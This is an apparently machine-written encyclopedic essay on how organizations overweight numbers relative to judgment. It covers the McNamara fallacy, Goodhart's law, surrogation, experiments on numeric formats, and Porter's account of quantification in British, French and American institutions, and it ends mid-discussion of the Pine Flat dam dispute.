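# Legibility bias in organizations: the McNamara fallacy and trust in numbers

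## What it means for numbers to crowd out judgment

An organization facing a contested decision usually has both metrics and expert judgment to go on. A metric, such as sales, waiting times or clicks, is a number that somebody collects regularly to stand for something the organization cares about. Expert judgment is a conclusion that a person with relevant experience has reached and cannot fully reduce to stated rules. The two often agree, but when they don't, organizations tend to go with the number, and critics have long argued that they do so too readily.

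*The Dictatorship of Data*, by Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger in MIT Technology Review, gives a small example from Google. Marissa Mayer, then a top executive there, had staff test 41 shades of blue for a toolbar to see which ones people used more. Google's top designer, Douglas Bowman, resigned in 2009, soon after an argument with colleagues who wanted proof of whether a border should be three, four or five pixels wide. Bowman wrote that in a company full of engineers, data "eventually becomes a crutch for every decision".

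Bowman wasn't obviously right. Testing on real users is a better way to find out which blue people use more than relying on a designer's eye. But those tests don't show whether a page assembled from several hundred separate winners works as a whole, and Google was presumably paying a top designer partly to judge that. A designer who has to prove each choice separately, down to the borders, has no way to raise that concern.

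### Robert McNamara and the fallacy named after him

The best-known name for this problem, the McNamara fallacy, comes from Robert McNamara (1916–2009), US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. McNamara became an assistant professor at Harvard Business School at 24, the youngest there, and in the Second World War joined Statistical Control, a team that brought data-driven management to the American military. The military needed this because it did not know what spare aircraft parts it had, how many, or where. MIT Technology Review reports that better procurement alone saved $3.6 billion in 1943. Stevenson writes in *McNamara Revolution* that McNamara's work as a statistician included finding ways to improve bombing missions in the Pacific.

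After the war, members of the team went to the floundering Ford Motor Company. These "Whiz Kids" turned it around, though they had known nothing about making cars. On November 9, 1960, Ford made McNamara its first president from outside the Ford family. *The Outsider*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that he accepted John F. Kennedy's offer to run the Pentagon thirty-four days later. He oversaw the escalation in Vietnam, a war whose defining statistic was the count of enemy dead, and then left to lead the World Bank.

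McNamara's stated view of numbers was more careful than his legend suggests. Critics at Ford complained that he had no feel for the product, and said that after a weekend with a sporty V-8 Thunderbird he grumbled about the gas mileage. But in a 1967 speech, as defense secretary, he granted that graphs and balance sheets cannot capture every human situation. He then argued that failing to count what can be counted means accepting "something less than the full range of reason". His argument does not address what happens to things that cannot be counted, which is the concern of the McNamara fallacy.

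Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist and opinion researcher with a marketing research firm, gave the fallacy its name in a speech called "The New Odds", delivered to the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971. The magazine *Sales Management* printed a version on November 15 under the title "Interpreting the New Life Styles", which is where Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* locates the famous passage. It describes a descent in four steps:

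1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich had no quarrel with this as far as it goes.
2. Set aside what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Yankelovich called this artificial and misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure can't be very important. This is "blindness".
4. Conclude that what is hard to measure doesn't exist. This is "suicide".

A manager at the second step still knows that information is missing and has decided, perhaps under a deadline, to work around the gap. By the fourth step, the manager no longer knows the gap is there. Yankelovich's one-sentence definition covers both cases. It says people measure only the easy parts of a problem either because the other parts are difficult or because they assume those parts are trivial or absent. Leaving out the difficult parts can be an honest shortcut, but assuming they are trivial or absent is a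 false belief, and people who hold it don't look for the missing information.

The arbitrary number in step two is easy to overlook. A committee that scores a product's "brand fit" at seven out of ten has considered brand fit, but it has put a guess in the same column as the sales figures, where a later reader can't tell them apart.

The passage often circulates with the wrong source. In *The McNamara Fallacy*, for example, Stavrow credits it to "Corporate Priorities: A continuing study of the new demands on business" and dates it 1972. The words were in print by November 1971, and Yankelovich had spoken them a month earlier. The management writer Charles Handy later popularized the phrase in *The Empty Raincoat*, as Kelleher (2021) notes in *'McNamara's' and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*. Its use has since spread far beyond marketing, and O'Mahony (2017) applies it to hospital mortality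 data, the targets of Britain's National Health Service and quality assurance in medicine.

Writers also disagree about whether the phrase refers to McNamara's time as a car executive or as defense secretary. Many assume the latter. The paper *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices* ties the phrase to faulty military metrics such as the body count. The 1971 article points to Ford. According to Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich described presenting research to Ford in McNamara's time on what small cars meant to people and on those people's demographics. In his account, Ford's people threw out the meanings and kept the demographics, which were less significant. A reader commenting on Sketchplanations, the newsletter that carried Jono's piece, cites a scan of the magazine page and says outright that the name came from Ford and not from McNamara's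 conduct of the war.

That is probably right about the source of the idea, but it may oversimplify what Yankelovich had in mind. He granted in the speech that the McNamara method had won deserved praise in government as well as in business, and an American audience in October 1971 would almost certainly have thought of Vietnam on hearing the name. Ford was his worked example, and the war was most likely part of the context. Yankelovich could not have blamed the fallacy for America's defeat in a 1971 speech, as is sometimes claimed, because the war did not end until 1975.

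The Ford story is weak evidence of harm. The Falcon, Ford's small car of those years, was the most successful of Detroit's new compacts, according to Ate Up With Motor's *The Salesman and the Statistician*. Throwing away the meanings may have done other harm, but it did not visibly ruin Ford's small-car business.

Yankelovich was not opposed to counting either. The 1971 article calls McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man", and Yankelovich made a living from surveys. He gave figures even for public confidence, which is about as intangible as anything in marketing. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) quotes them from a speech he gave to the same club: the share of the public confident that business could balance profit against service had averaged 56 percent in the years through 1969 and was 29 percent in 1970.

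### When a preference for numbers is a bias

Legibility is the degree to which someone far from a situation can understand it and compare it with others, usually because somebody has already put it into standard categories or numbers. The political scientist James Scott popularized the word in his account of how states simplify what they govern. Legibility bias means giving evidence more weight than its reliability and relevance warrant because it is easy to record, compare and pass on. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term in any field. The closest term is "measurability bias", a preference for options simply because they are easier to measure, but legibility bias concerns how people weigh what they know rather than what they choose.

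A measurement can be reliable without being very relevant to a decision. Jono first came across the McNamara fallacy in an article about bicycles. A scale gives a bicycle's weight almost without error, and all else being equal, a lighter bicycle is better. Riders also care about handling, upkeep and whether parts break, but these are harder to measure and to compare across models, so weight tends to dominate the discussion. A buyer who lets weight decide the purchase has an accurate figure but overestimates how much it matters.

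Reliability is the harder of the two to establish, because it requires a track record. Suppose a factory's automatic test flags 30 of every 100 faulty machines and 10 of every 100 sound ones, and a veteran inspector feels uneasy about machines at the same rates but can't explain why. Either alarm is three times as likely for a faulty machine as for a sound one, so either one alone should carry the same weight with the factory manager. A manager who knows both records but stops the line for the test and dismisses the inspector's unease is showing legibility bias.

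Suppose the inspector felt uneasy about 25 of every 100 sound machines instead of 10. That unease would then be barely more common with faulty machines than with sound ones, and the manager would be right to go with the test. A preference for numbers is therefore a bias only when the numerical form of evidence leads people to give it more weight than its quality justifies.

In most organizations nobody has kept the inspector's record. The manager has to weigh a known error rate against a colleague's frown, without knowing whether the missing figure is nearer to 10 or to 25. Some caution about the frown is reasonable, but treating it as worthless is not, because the lack of a record doesn't show that the colleague is often wrong. Much of the disagreement about numbers and judgment is about what a sensible person should assume when the record is missing.

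### Ignoring, corrupting and mistaking a measure

Critics of metrics tend to conflate three failures that have different causes: ignoring what nobody has measured, corrupting a measure by rewarding people for improving it, and mistaking a measure for what it stands for. The example of a hospital that records how long emergency patients wait is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a hospital director must choose between two staff schedules, using accurate figures that nobody's pay or reputation depends on. The senior nurse warns that the faster schedule will exhaust the night staff until they quit. The director knows that speed and good care are different things, but picks the faster schedule because there is a figure for waiting times and none for exhaustion. This is the McNamara fallacy on its own, since nobody has cheated or misunderstood what the figure means. Legibility bias is a little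 broader, because it also covers cases where the director gives the nurse's warning some weight, but too little.

Now suppose the government fines hospitals when patients wait more than four hours. Staff keep new arrivals in ambulances outside until they are sure of seeing them within the limit, as some English hospitals did under a similar target. The recorded wait falls, although patients are seen no sooner. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which Jono gives in its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The figure becomes unreliable even if the director sees exactly what is going on and takes the nurse's warnings seriously.

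The historian Jerry Muller, in Knowledge at Wharton, distinguishes between using data to diagnose problems and using it to reward and punish people. A police department does the first when it consults crime reports to decide where to send its cars. When managers do the second, the people being judged start to game the measurements. Something similar happened at Ford under McNamara, when the company ordered factories to use up all the parts for one model before starting on the next. Line managers met the order by dumping the leftover parts in a nearby river. MIT Technology Review reports that the joke at the factory was that a person could walk on water there, on top of rusted pieces of 1950 and 1951 cars.

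Finally, even if the hospital faces no fines, its figures are honest, and its director heeds the nurse and turns down the faster schedule, the director can still slip into treating waiting time as if it were quality of care. When the average wait drops by ten minutes, the director announces that patients are getting better care, and believes it. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, which means that a measure has replaced the thing it measures in someone's mind.

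Google's hiring was a nearly pure case of numbers crowding out judgment. Its founders long insisted on seeing every candidate's score on the SAT, the American college admission test, as a measure of potential. Managers in their forties could hardly game a test they had taken as teenagers, so Goodhart's law didn't apply. Yet the company kept asking for the scores long after its own studies had found no correlation between them and job performance. The founders may have mistaken the score for potential itself, or perhaps nobody got around to removing the question.

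In practice, one failure makes another more likely. A director who mistakes short waits for good care will see little harm in paying bonuses for them. But the failures need different remedies, and abolishing the bonus won't help a director who can't take in what the nurse is saying.

### Four explanations

Few people doubt that organizations lean on numbers, but they disagree about why and about how often it is a mistake. Yankelovich's explanation is that people who manage by measurement gradually stop noticing whatever the measurements leave out. Another is that officials who face distrustful outsiders use numbers because they can defend a calculation done by fixed rules, whereas a personal judgment would look like favoritism or whim. A third is that an expert's unquantified judgment depends on context that is lost each time someone passes it up the chain of command, while a number still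 looks the same at the top. Others see little to explain, because they think numbers usually give better predictions than experts do and should therefore be preferred.

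## The view that decision-makers stop noticing what they cannot measure

Yankelovich attributes the bias to how individuals think. His explanation does not require a distrustful public or a chain of command, so it predicts that the bias will appear even when one person decides alone, which psychologists can test. The bias does appear in that case, but the evidence that the person has stopped noticing what they cannot measure is much weaker.

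### Fischer, Muller and Nguyen

A year before Yankelovich's speech, the American historian David Hackett Fischer described a "quantitative fallacy" among scholars in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), "the idea that the facts which count best count most". His main example is a 1965 book by Jackson Main on social class in revolutionary America. Main counted incomes, property, occupations and spending, and concluded that class rested on property rather than on inherited status. Fischer argued that Main's reliance on counting had biased his conclusion toward property, which is easier to count than the deference that inherited status also involved.

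Fischer also criticized Richard Merritt, who had tried to measure the colonists' growing sense of community by counting American and British symbols in seven colonial newspapers. Merritt counted mentions whether or not they were friendly, though he knew what this left out. He had pointed out himself that, by the same standard, Adolf Hitler's speeches would show a sense of community with the Jews.

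Fischer thought historians should count everything they can, and he called the opposite error the "antinomian fallacy", the belief that the facts easiest to count matter least. His cases of relying too much on numbers fit a psychological explanation, because neither Main nor Merritt had a boss who wanted figures. But the historian Bernard Bailyn, reviewing Main's book in 1966, criticized its "exaggerated insistence on quantification". That another historian noticed what Main had missed is a reason not to assume that a whole profession or company shares one member's blind spot.

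Jerry Muller is concerned with managers rather than scholars. His *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) describes the beliefs behind "metric fixation", including that standardized numbers can and should replace judgment gained from experience, and that pay and penalties tied to those numbers are the best way to motivate people. A third belief, which strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* includes in its summary, equates transparency with accountability. Muller defines metric fixation as "the persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences".

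This means the problem can also spread between people, since a manager can pick up the belief from colleagues without ever having been impressed by a number. Muller remarks in Knowledge at Wharton that if a new organization has no metrics, outside consultants will supply them. The word "persistence" is the weak point in Muller's definition. Managers may keep a bad metric because they believe in it, or because they know it is bad and find it useful for protecting themselves. The definition fits the first kind of manager, but the two look much alike from outside.

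The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further and argues that metrics can change what people want. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they were short of the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that the friends never consciously decided to rank steps so high.

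Value capture, in Nguyen's definition, happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Clear values have an advantage both when people reason privately and when they justify themselves to others. The drawback is that people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience. In Nguyen's phrase, we "buy our values off the rack". Nguyen has since written a book on the subject, *The Score* (2026). In an interview with the podcaster Chris Hayes, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen said that a technology or an institution can equally supply the simplified version.

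If Nguyen is right, some of the usual remedies won't work. Main still wanted to know how class worked, so a reviewer could show him what he had missed. But reminding John and Shelley that the opera is beautiful won't help if they no longer consider beauty when planning their vacation. However, the vacation story is a secondhand anecdote about two people, who may simply have wanted to get fit.

### The same choice in words and in numbers

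Much better evidence comes from *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024), which reports 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants. In the basic design, everyone chooses between the same two options, each better than the other on one of two attributes. Some people see the first attribute as a number and the second in words or pictures, while the rest see the formats swapped.

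In one of these experiments, 2,000 people imagined deciding which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer had a 95 percent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 percent chance of staying with the company, while the other's chances were 80 percent and 90 percent. When a phrase such as "almost certain" replaced a percentage, participants got a key showing which percentage it stood for. Two extra groups saw both attributes in the same format.

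| How participants saw the two attributes | Share who promoted the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Advancement in numbers, retention in words | 44.2% |
| Retention in numbers, advancement in words | 21.8% |

Choices were much the same whether both attributes were given in words or both in numbers. When one was in words and the other in numbers, choices shifted by 22 percentage points toward whichever engineer was better on the numerical attribute. Each fact was as reliable and relevant in words as in numbers, so the shift is a nearly pure case of legibility bias.

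The effect appeared in many other settings. Among 1,000 people choosing between hotels, 51.6 percent took the expensive, highly rated one when ratings were shown as numbers and prices as rows of cash symbols, compared with 33.0 percent when the formats were reversed. In a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults directing a real one-dollar donation, the gap was 30 percentage points. In the main experiments for which Chang and colleagues report Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages, it ranges from about 0.25 to 0.62. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

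In one experiment, participants hired one of two real online workers and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores on a math game and on a game about judging angles. The math score was the better predictor of trivia performance. Participants who saw the math score as a bar graph and the angles score as a number gave the math score too little weight and earned 6 percent less than those who saw the reverse. The bias therefore lowers earnings when the number is attached to the less useful attribute, but not when it is attached to the more useful one. An experimenter can choose at random which attribute gets a number, but organizations tend to have numbers for whatever was easy to count.

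Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easy to compare. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but harder to judge the distance between "almost certain" and "very good chance." To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two park projects, one with a larger benefit to the community and the other more efficient. One attribute was shown in numbers and the other as a bar graph. Some people saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same fractions in an awkward form, 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was shown in numbers and 75.0 percent when efficiency was. With the awkward scores, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, so people no longer favored the attribute shown in numbers and leaned slightly toward the one shown as a bar graph.

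In the donation experiment, the effect was stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no difference. This is a little worrying for organizations where many people are comfortable with numbers, though no one in these experiments was making decisions for an organization.

In 1996, Christopher Hsee showed how much comparison matters by asking people what they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the neat one ($24 versus $20), but people who saw both offered more for the torn one ($27 versus $19). Without a comparison, it was hard to tell whether 20,000 entries was a lot, but easy to tell that a torn cover was bad. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for how easily an attribute can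 be judged. Chang and colleagues argue that ease of comparison has an effect beyond evaluability, because the effect they found persisted when people had equal information about both attributes, and even when they saw only one hotel and had to say whether they would book it.

Later experiments on related questions mostly fit. In *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* (2026), adding exact percentages and averages to graphs of customer ratings for every product left people's rankings almost unchanged, which agrees with the first two rows of the table. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports that people set lower reservation prices, the price at which they would just agree to a deal, when they read that something was "likely" than when they read the matching number. The gap remained among people who had understood the phrase as intended, though the statistical evidence for it was modest.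 The results in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) are more mixed. People gave more weight to quantitative information when they judged treatments side by side. When they judged them one after another, or simply had to choose, they relied more on qualitative features that were easy to assess, so a plain word can outweigh a difficult number if ease of assessment is what matters.

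### What the experiments leave out

The people in these experiments were mostly alone at a screen, with nobody to persuade and no report to write. That is the best argument that the cause lies at least partly in how people think.

When Chang and colleagues asked participants to recall the hotels' prices and ratings, they were right 93.3 percent of the time for the attribute given in numbers and 91.7 percent for the other. This small difference did not explain their choices. In a restaurant version of the experiment, putting the cost in numbers did not make people more likely to call cost the more important attribute. People remember the unquantified attribute and still think it matters, but they give it too little weight. Yankelovich's last two steps differ from this underweighting because the manager presumes that the unmeasured thing is unimportant or doesn't exist. A three-minute survey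 could hardly produce that belief, which might take years of monthly reports to develop.

Another limit is that all 21 experiments come from one team, and most participants earned around 30 or 40 cents. A field version on Facebook and Instagram attracted 236 people instead of the planned 1,000, and its 13-point gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More important, the attribute without a number was always a tidy rating, given as a word from a scale, a letter grade or a partly filled bar. A senior nurse's worry about exhausted night staff is very different. People might neglect it more because there is nothing to compare it with, or less because the nurse is in the room and can argue. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, psychologists have found that the story of one victim moves people more than statistics about many.

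Surrogation happens when people treat a measure as the thing it stands for. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested for it with two experiments on managers' pay. They expected people to replace a hard question, such as whether customers are loyal, with an easier one, such as whether the survey score is up, and to do so most when their pay depended on a single measure. Both experiments supported this, and people paid on several measures of the same goal surrogated less. A likely reason is that two measures sometimes disagree, which reminds people that neither is the goal.

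*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, by the same three researchers, found that managers who had helped choose the strategy were also less prone to surrogation. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that phrases naming measures, more than phrases naming strategic goals, produced brain activity like that for concrete words. This is suggestive, but it is only weak evidence about what people decide.

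The surrogation results support Nguyen's view more than the idea that the mind has a fixed defect. People do lose sight of the goal, but how often depends on how the company pays them and whether it consults them, and a company can change both.

### Progression-free survival in cancer trials

Critics of measurement in medicine often point to progression-free survival, the time from when a patient enters a cancer trial until the tumor grows past a set limit or the patient dies. Under the usual rules for solid tumors, the limit is a 20 percent increase in the combined diameter of selected tumors on a scan, and a new tumor also counts as progression. Patients want to live longer or feel better, and a delay on a scan may bring neither. Two oncologists, Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer, put the question in the title of a 2012 article, *Progression-Free Survival: Meaningful or Simply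 Measurable?*

The drug bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, shows the risk of approving a cancer drug because it delays progression, without good evidence that it extends life. In a trial that Kathy Miller and colleagues reported in 2007, adding it to chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this use in 2008 because of the delay in progression. It withdrew the approval in 2011, after further trials had found shorter delays and still no gain in survival.

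Defenders of the measure reply that tumors grow before patients die, so a trial using it can finish sooner, often with fewer people. The time saved matters a great deal to someone who has a year or two to live. Measuring overall survival can also hide a real benefit, because patients whose cancer progresses go on to other treatments, sometimes including the drug on trial.

The reply is a good one, and it makes the case a poor example of decision-makers failing to notice what they can't measure. Overall survival is easy to count, so the main choice here is between an early number and a late one. The 2008 approval was conditional on further evidence, and the regulators reversed it when that evidence came. The specialists also remained aware of the problem. Eisenhauer had led the 2009 revision of the rules oncologists use to decide that a tumor has grown. Quality of life is harder to measure,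 and the experiments seem most relevant there. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a terminally ill patient who must weigh life expectancy in months against quality of life, which has no such unit. It advises doctors who can't put a number on one side to stress how large the difference is.

### Whether discussion among specialists corrects the bias

Organizations seldom leave such choices to one person, and a group discussion might correct the bias or make it worse. Some evidence comes from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose committees of clinicians, other experts and lay members write guidelines for health and social care. *Understanding the role of qualitative evidence synthesis in health and social care* (Carmona, Carroll and Baxter, 2026) reports interviews with 12 committee members and technical staff about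 reviews that pool qualitative research, such as interviews and focus groups with patients.

Most treated qualitative research as secondary. One staff member described the committees' attitude as "we make our recommendations on the numbers because that is the proper science". Ease seems to have played a part, much as it did in the experiments. A committee chair said that colleagues can skim a six-page quantitative paper and reappraise it during the meeting, but cannot do that with a 20-page qualitative one. A staff member said that with quantitative results, everything you need is usually on the slide, whereas after one large qualitative review "everyone just kind of wanted to give up and go home".

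Carmona and colleagues point out that the committees' preference for quantitative research is right for some questions. Whether a drug works is mostly a matter for controlled trials. Whether patients will tolerate it or can get to the clinic is a different kind of question, but committee members tended to rank qualitative research second there too. They also judged qualitative studies by sample size, a standard made for other purposes, and seemed largely unaware of how little they knew about the methods. They knew the qualitative evidence existed but had a blind spot about its quality.

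Interviews with twelve people from three committees can't show how common this is, and the lead author works at NICE. There was also no comparison group to show whether discussion made the bias larger or smaller. The interviews do suggest that specialists can discuss unquantified evidence at length and still rank it below numerical evidence, but that this ranking can change. One staff member presented the qualitative findings on barriers to care first, and thought the committee then interpreted the numbers with those barriers in mind.

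Forgetting played little part, since some members complained that the qualitative reviews told them what they already knew. Staff found this useful because they hoped that having a problem documented in research would make it easier to keep a recommendation through NICE's own quality checks.

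## The view that numbers protect officials from distrust

The NICE staff who welcomed research on familiar problems wanted something they could cite when challenged. The historian Theodore Porter used that motive to explain quantification more generally in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials rely on calculation because other people don't trust their judgment, and that many officials would prefer to use it.

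In Porter's explanation, unlike Yankelovich's, an official may know what the numbers leave out and still rely on them. In that case, pointing out the omission makes no difference.

### Porter's argument

A short version of the argument appears in an essay by Porter (1996), *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, which uses taxes as an example. Nobody has found a formula for a fair tax bill, and a wise expert who looked at each household might do better than the tax code does. But people in one town would soon notice that people in the next were paying less, and would suspect the expert of abusing power. So governments write detailed rules and put up with the cases that the rules treat badly. The reasoning has four premises:

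1. Outsiders can't see inside an expert's judgment, so they have trouble telling good judgment from favoritism or whim.
2. A calculation done by fixed rules seems to leave no room for favoritism or whim, because anyone else who followed the rules would get the same answer.
3. Experts whose decisions outsiders can effectively challenge therefore adopt such rules, while experts whose standing is secure keep their discretion.
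4. Exposed experts adopt the rules even where they think their own judgment is more accurate, because otherwise they may lose the decision altogether.

Porter argues that a field's heavy reliance on fixed rules is more often a sign of political weakness than of maturity. He points out that statistical tests entered psychology mainly through parapsychology and educational psychology. Parapsychologists needed whatever credibility they could get, and school administrators were sorting hundreds of thousands of pupils while suspicious parents watched. One edition of the American psychologists' publication manual told researchers to treat a significance test result like a tax return: "Take what's coming to you, but no more."

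Porter calls this kind of rule-following mechanical objectivity, a phrase that the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison had used for scientific images made with as little human interference as possible. An official is objective in this sense if the result doesn't depend on who did the calculation, though the result can still be wrong. For example, if the rule is to value every flooded house at the same price, two engineers will agree about the damage even if their estimate is wrong.

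Members of a secure profession can reach agreement because they have trained together, know one another's work and share a sense of what a good result looks like, much of it unwritten. Porter's example is high-energy physics. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a "community of trust" in which the leading physicists rely mainly on a finely graded knowledge of each other and less on formal checks such as refereeing. This works well among a few hundred specialists, but a physicist's reputation for sound instincts means little to a congressional committee. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it suits people who don't know one another.

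The claim that experts lose accuracy when they accept rules is hard to check, since experts have good reason to say that their own judgment was better. It is easier to check whether experts who are exposed to distrust adopt rules while secure ones don't, because historians can compare professions with similar skills but very different degrees of security.

### Actuaries and accountants in Britain

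In the mid-nineteenth century, some new British life insurers collected premiums for a few years and then failed. Customers couldn't easily tell a bad company from a good one, because a life insurer collects money for decades before most of its claims fall due. In 1853 a select committee of the House of Commons asked how the government might tell good companies from bad ones. One obvious answer was to make every company value its obligations by the same rules and publish the result.

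Experienced actuaries from reputable companies told the committee that no such rules could work. Although they calculated for a living, they said that their methods could not deliver precision and that a sound company depended on judgment and discretion. Uniform rules, they said, might simply produce "uniform errors". About ten years earlier, the actuary Charles Ansell had told another committee that he feared the post of government actuary would go to some gentleman "of high mathematical talents" who had just left university and had no experience of the business.

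Actuaries largely succeeded in defending their discretion when Parliament passed the Life Assurance Companies Act in 1870, after a large insurer called the Albert had collapsed. The act required new companies to deposit £20,000 and all companies to publish accounts and regular valuations, but it left the methods and assumptions to each company's actuary. Accountants defended their discretion too. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the professionals also argued that too much openness would needlessly alarm the public, and proposed regulation through private understandings.

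American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders said that the numbers in a company's accounts are never informative enough by themselves and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Regulators worried that investors would lose confidence without standard categories. As Porter tells it, the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, from dictating everything. In 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox was still protesting that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". The Americans' arguments were no worse than the British ones, but they faced courts and regulators who were unwilling to take their word.

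The British professionals did not necessarily deserve to be believed. The Albert's policyholders had depended on professional discretion, and a standard valuation might have exposed the company sooner. Ravetz finds a similar weakness in how Britain handled "mad cow" disease more than a century later. He blames the epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to build a database of the affected cattle and herds.

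### State engineers in France

French state engineers are a harder test of this view, because they were better at calculation than almost anyone else in government. The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées (corps of bridges and roads) ran French public works and had its own school by the 1750s. From 1794 its recruits came through the École Polytechnique. Belhoste and Chatzis (2007) argue in *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power* that the École Polytechnique gave the state's engineers a unity and a collective identity they had lacked.

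These engineers were working out how to measure the benefits of public works about a century before American law required it. In 1832 Claude-Louis Navier valued a canal by multiplying the saving on each ton by all the traffic the canal would carry. In 1844 Jules Dupuit, an engineer in the same corps, showed why this gives too high a figure. If a canal cuts the cost of moving a ton of stone from 20 francs to 10, and traffic grows from 1,000 tons a year to 5,000, Navier's method gives a yearly benefit of 5,000 × 10, or 50,000 francs. But nobody was willing to ship the extra 4,000 tons at 20 francs, so those shippers gain less than 10 francs a ton. The true benefit is between 10,000 and 50,000 francs, depending on the most that each shipper would have paid, which can't be learned by counting barges.

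Economists still use Dupuit's idea, but the corps did not turn it into a test that every project had to pass. Its engineers estimated costs and traffic, and senior engineers then weighed the estimates alongside military needs, regional claims and the shape of the national network. The railway law of 1842 followed a plan of lines radiating from Paris that the corps' chief, Alexis Legrand, had championed. It did not rank the lines by benefit-cost ratio.

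The French had the most technical skill but were not the first to decide by formula, which suggests that skill isn't what leads a profession to do so. Porter thinks the French could hold back because they belonged to an elite, and other powerful people accepted its right to decide. Frédéric Le Play, a French social researcher who had trained as an engineer, wrote in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy doesn't really need statistics, because its rulers have been raised to govern. He thought statistics might help the inexperienced people then rising to high office, though only as a poor substitute for deep understanding.

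The French engineers did have critics. Towns lobbied for their own railway lines, deputies complained, and the law required public inquiries before large projects could go ahead. But few of these critics could produce an engineer of equal standing with a different set of figures, whereas the Americans faced opponents who had their own numbers. This difference may matter more than the amount of distrust, because an expert can ignore many complaints from people who have no figures of their own.

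### The Army Corps of Engineers

Cost-benefit analysis means putting a money value on all of a project's expected benefits and costs, then comparing the totals. It developed in public agencies, especially the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defenses and waterways. Porter (2007) notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers were using it before economists became involved.

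Porter writes in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of *Trust in Numbers*, that early in the twentieth century most people accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority, so the Corps had little reason to standardize its methods. The members of Congress who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not inquire very closely. In 1927 Congress directed the Corps to study all the major river basins, and over the next decade the Corps produced many reports that included some figures for costs and benefits.

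The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the federal government to take part in flood control only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. Within a few years Congress wrote similar rules for navigation and irrigation. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the act as one of Congress's heroic efforts "to control its own bad habits". The rule also gave politicians some protection from blame, because a senator could tell a disappointed town that engineers had found the costs of its levee to be greater than the benefits.

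Congress had not specified how to value a benefit, and as spending on water projects grew, people with money at stake began to ask how the Corps did it. Electric utilities, which regarded public dams as creeping socialism, argued that the Corps exaggerated the value of the dams' power by ignoring how demand varies during the day. Railroads, which competed with barges, attacked its forecasts of freight on new waterways. Porter describes how both industries sent representatives to once-friendly congressional hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling, its interest rates and the savings it expected over other kinds of transport. They stopped few projects, but after about 1940 the Corps could no longer justify its estimates just by citing its officers' knowledge of rivers.

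The Corps's most damaging opponent was another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states. In 1940 the Bureau and the Corps each recommended a dam at Pine Flat, on the Kings River in California. The designs were similar. The plans differed mainly in who would run the dam and on what terms farmers would get the water, as judges Crocker (1972) and Browning (1976) later explained in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* and, on appeal, *United States of America v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*.

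| | Corps of Engineers | Bureau of Reclamation |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The Corps | The Bureau |
| Operator | Local interests, under War Department rules | The Bureau |
| How water users repay the irrigation share | One lump sum | 40 annual installments |
| Limit on water for holdings over 160 acres | None proposed | Yes, under reclamation law |

Under the 160-acre limit, owners of larger farms could get the dam's water for their excess land only if they agreed to sell that land at a price that excluded any value the dam added. In one water district of the Tulare Lake Basin, holdings above the limit covered more than 157,000 of 188,000 acres. These holdings averaged 2,600 acres, and one company's tract exceeded 60,000. Their owners badly wanted the dam to count as flood control.

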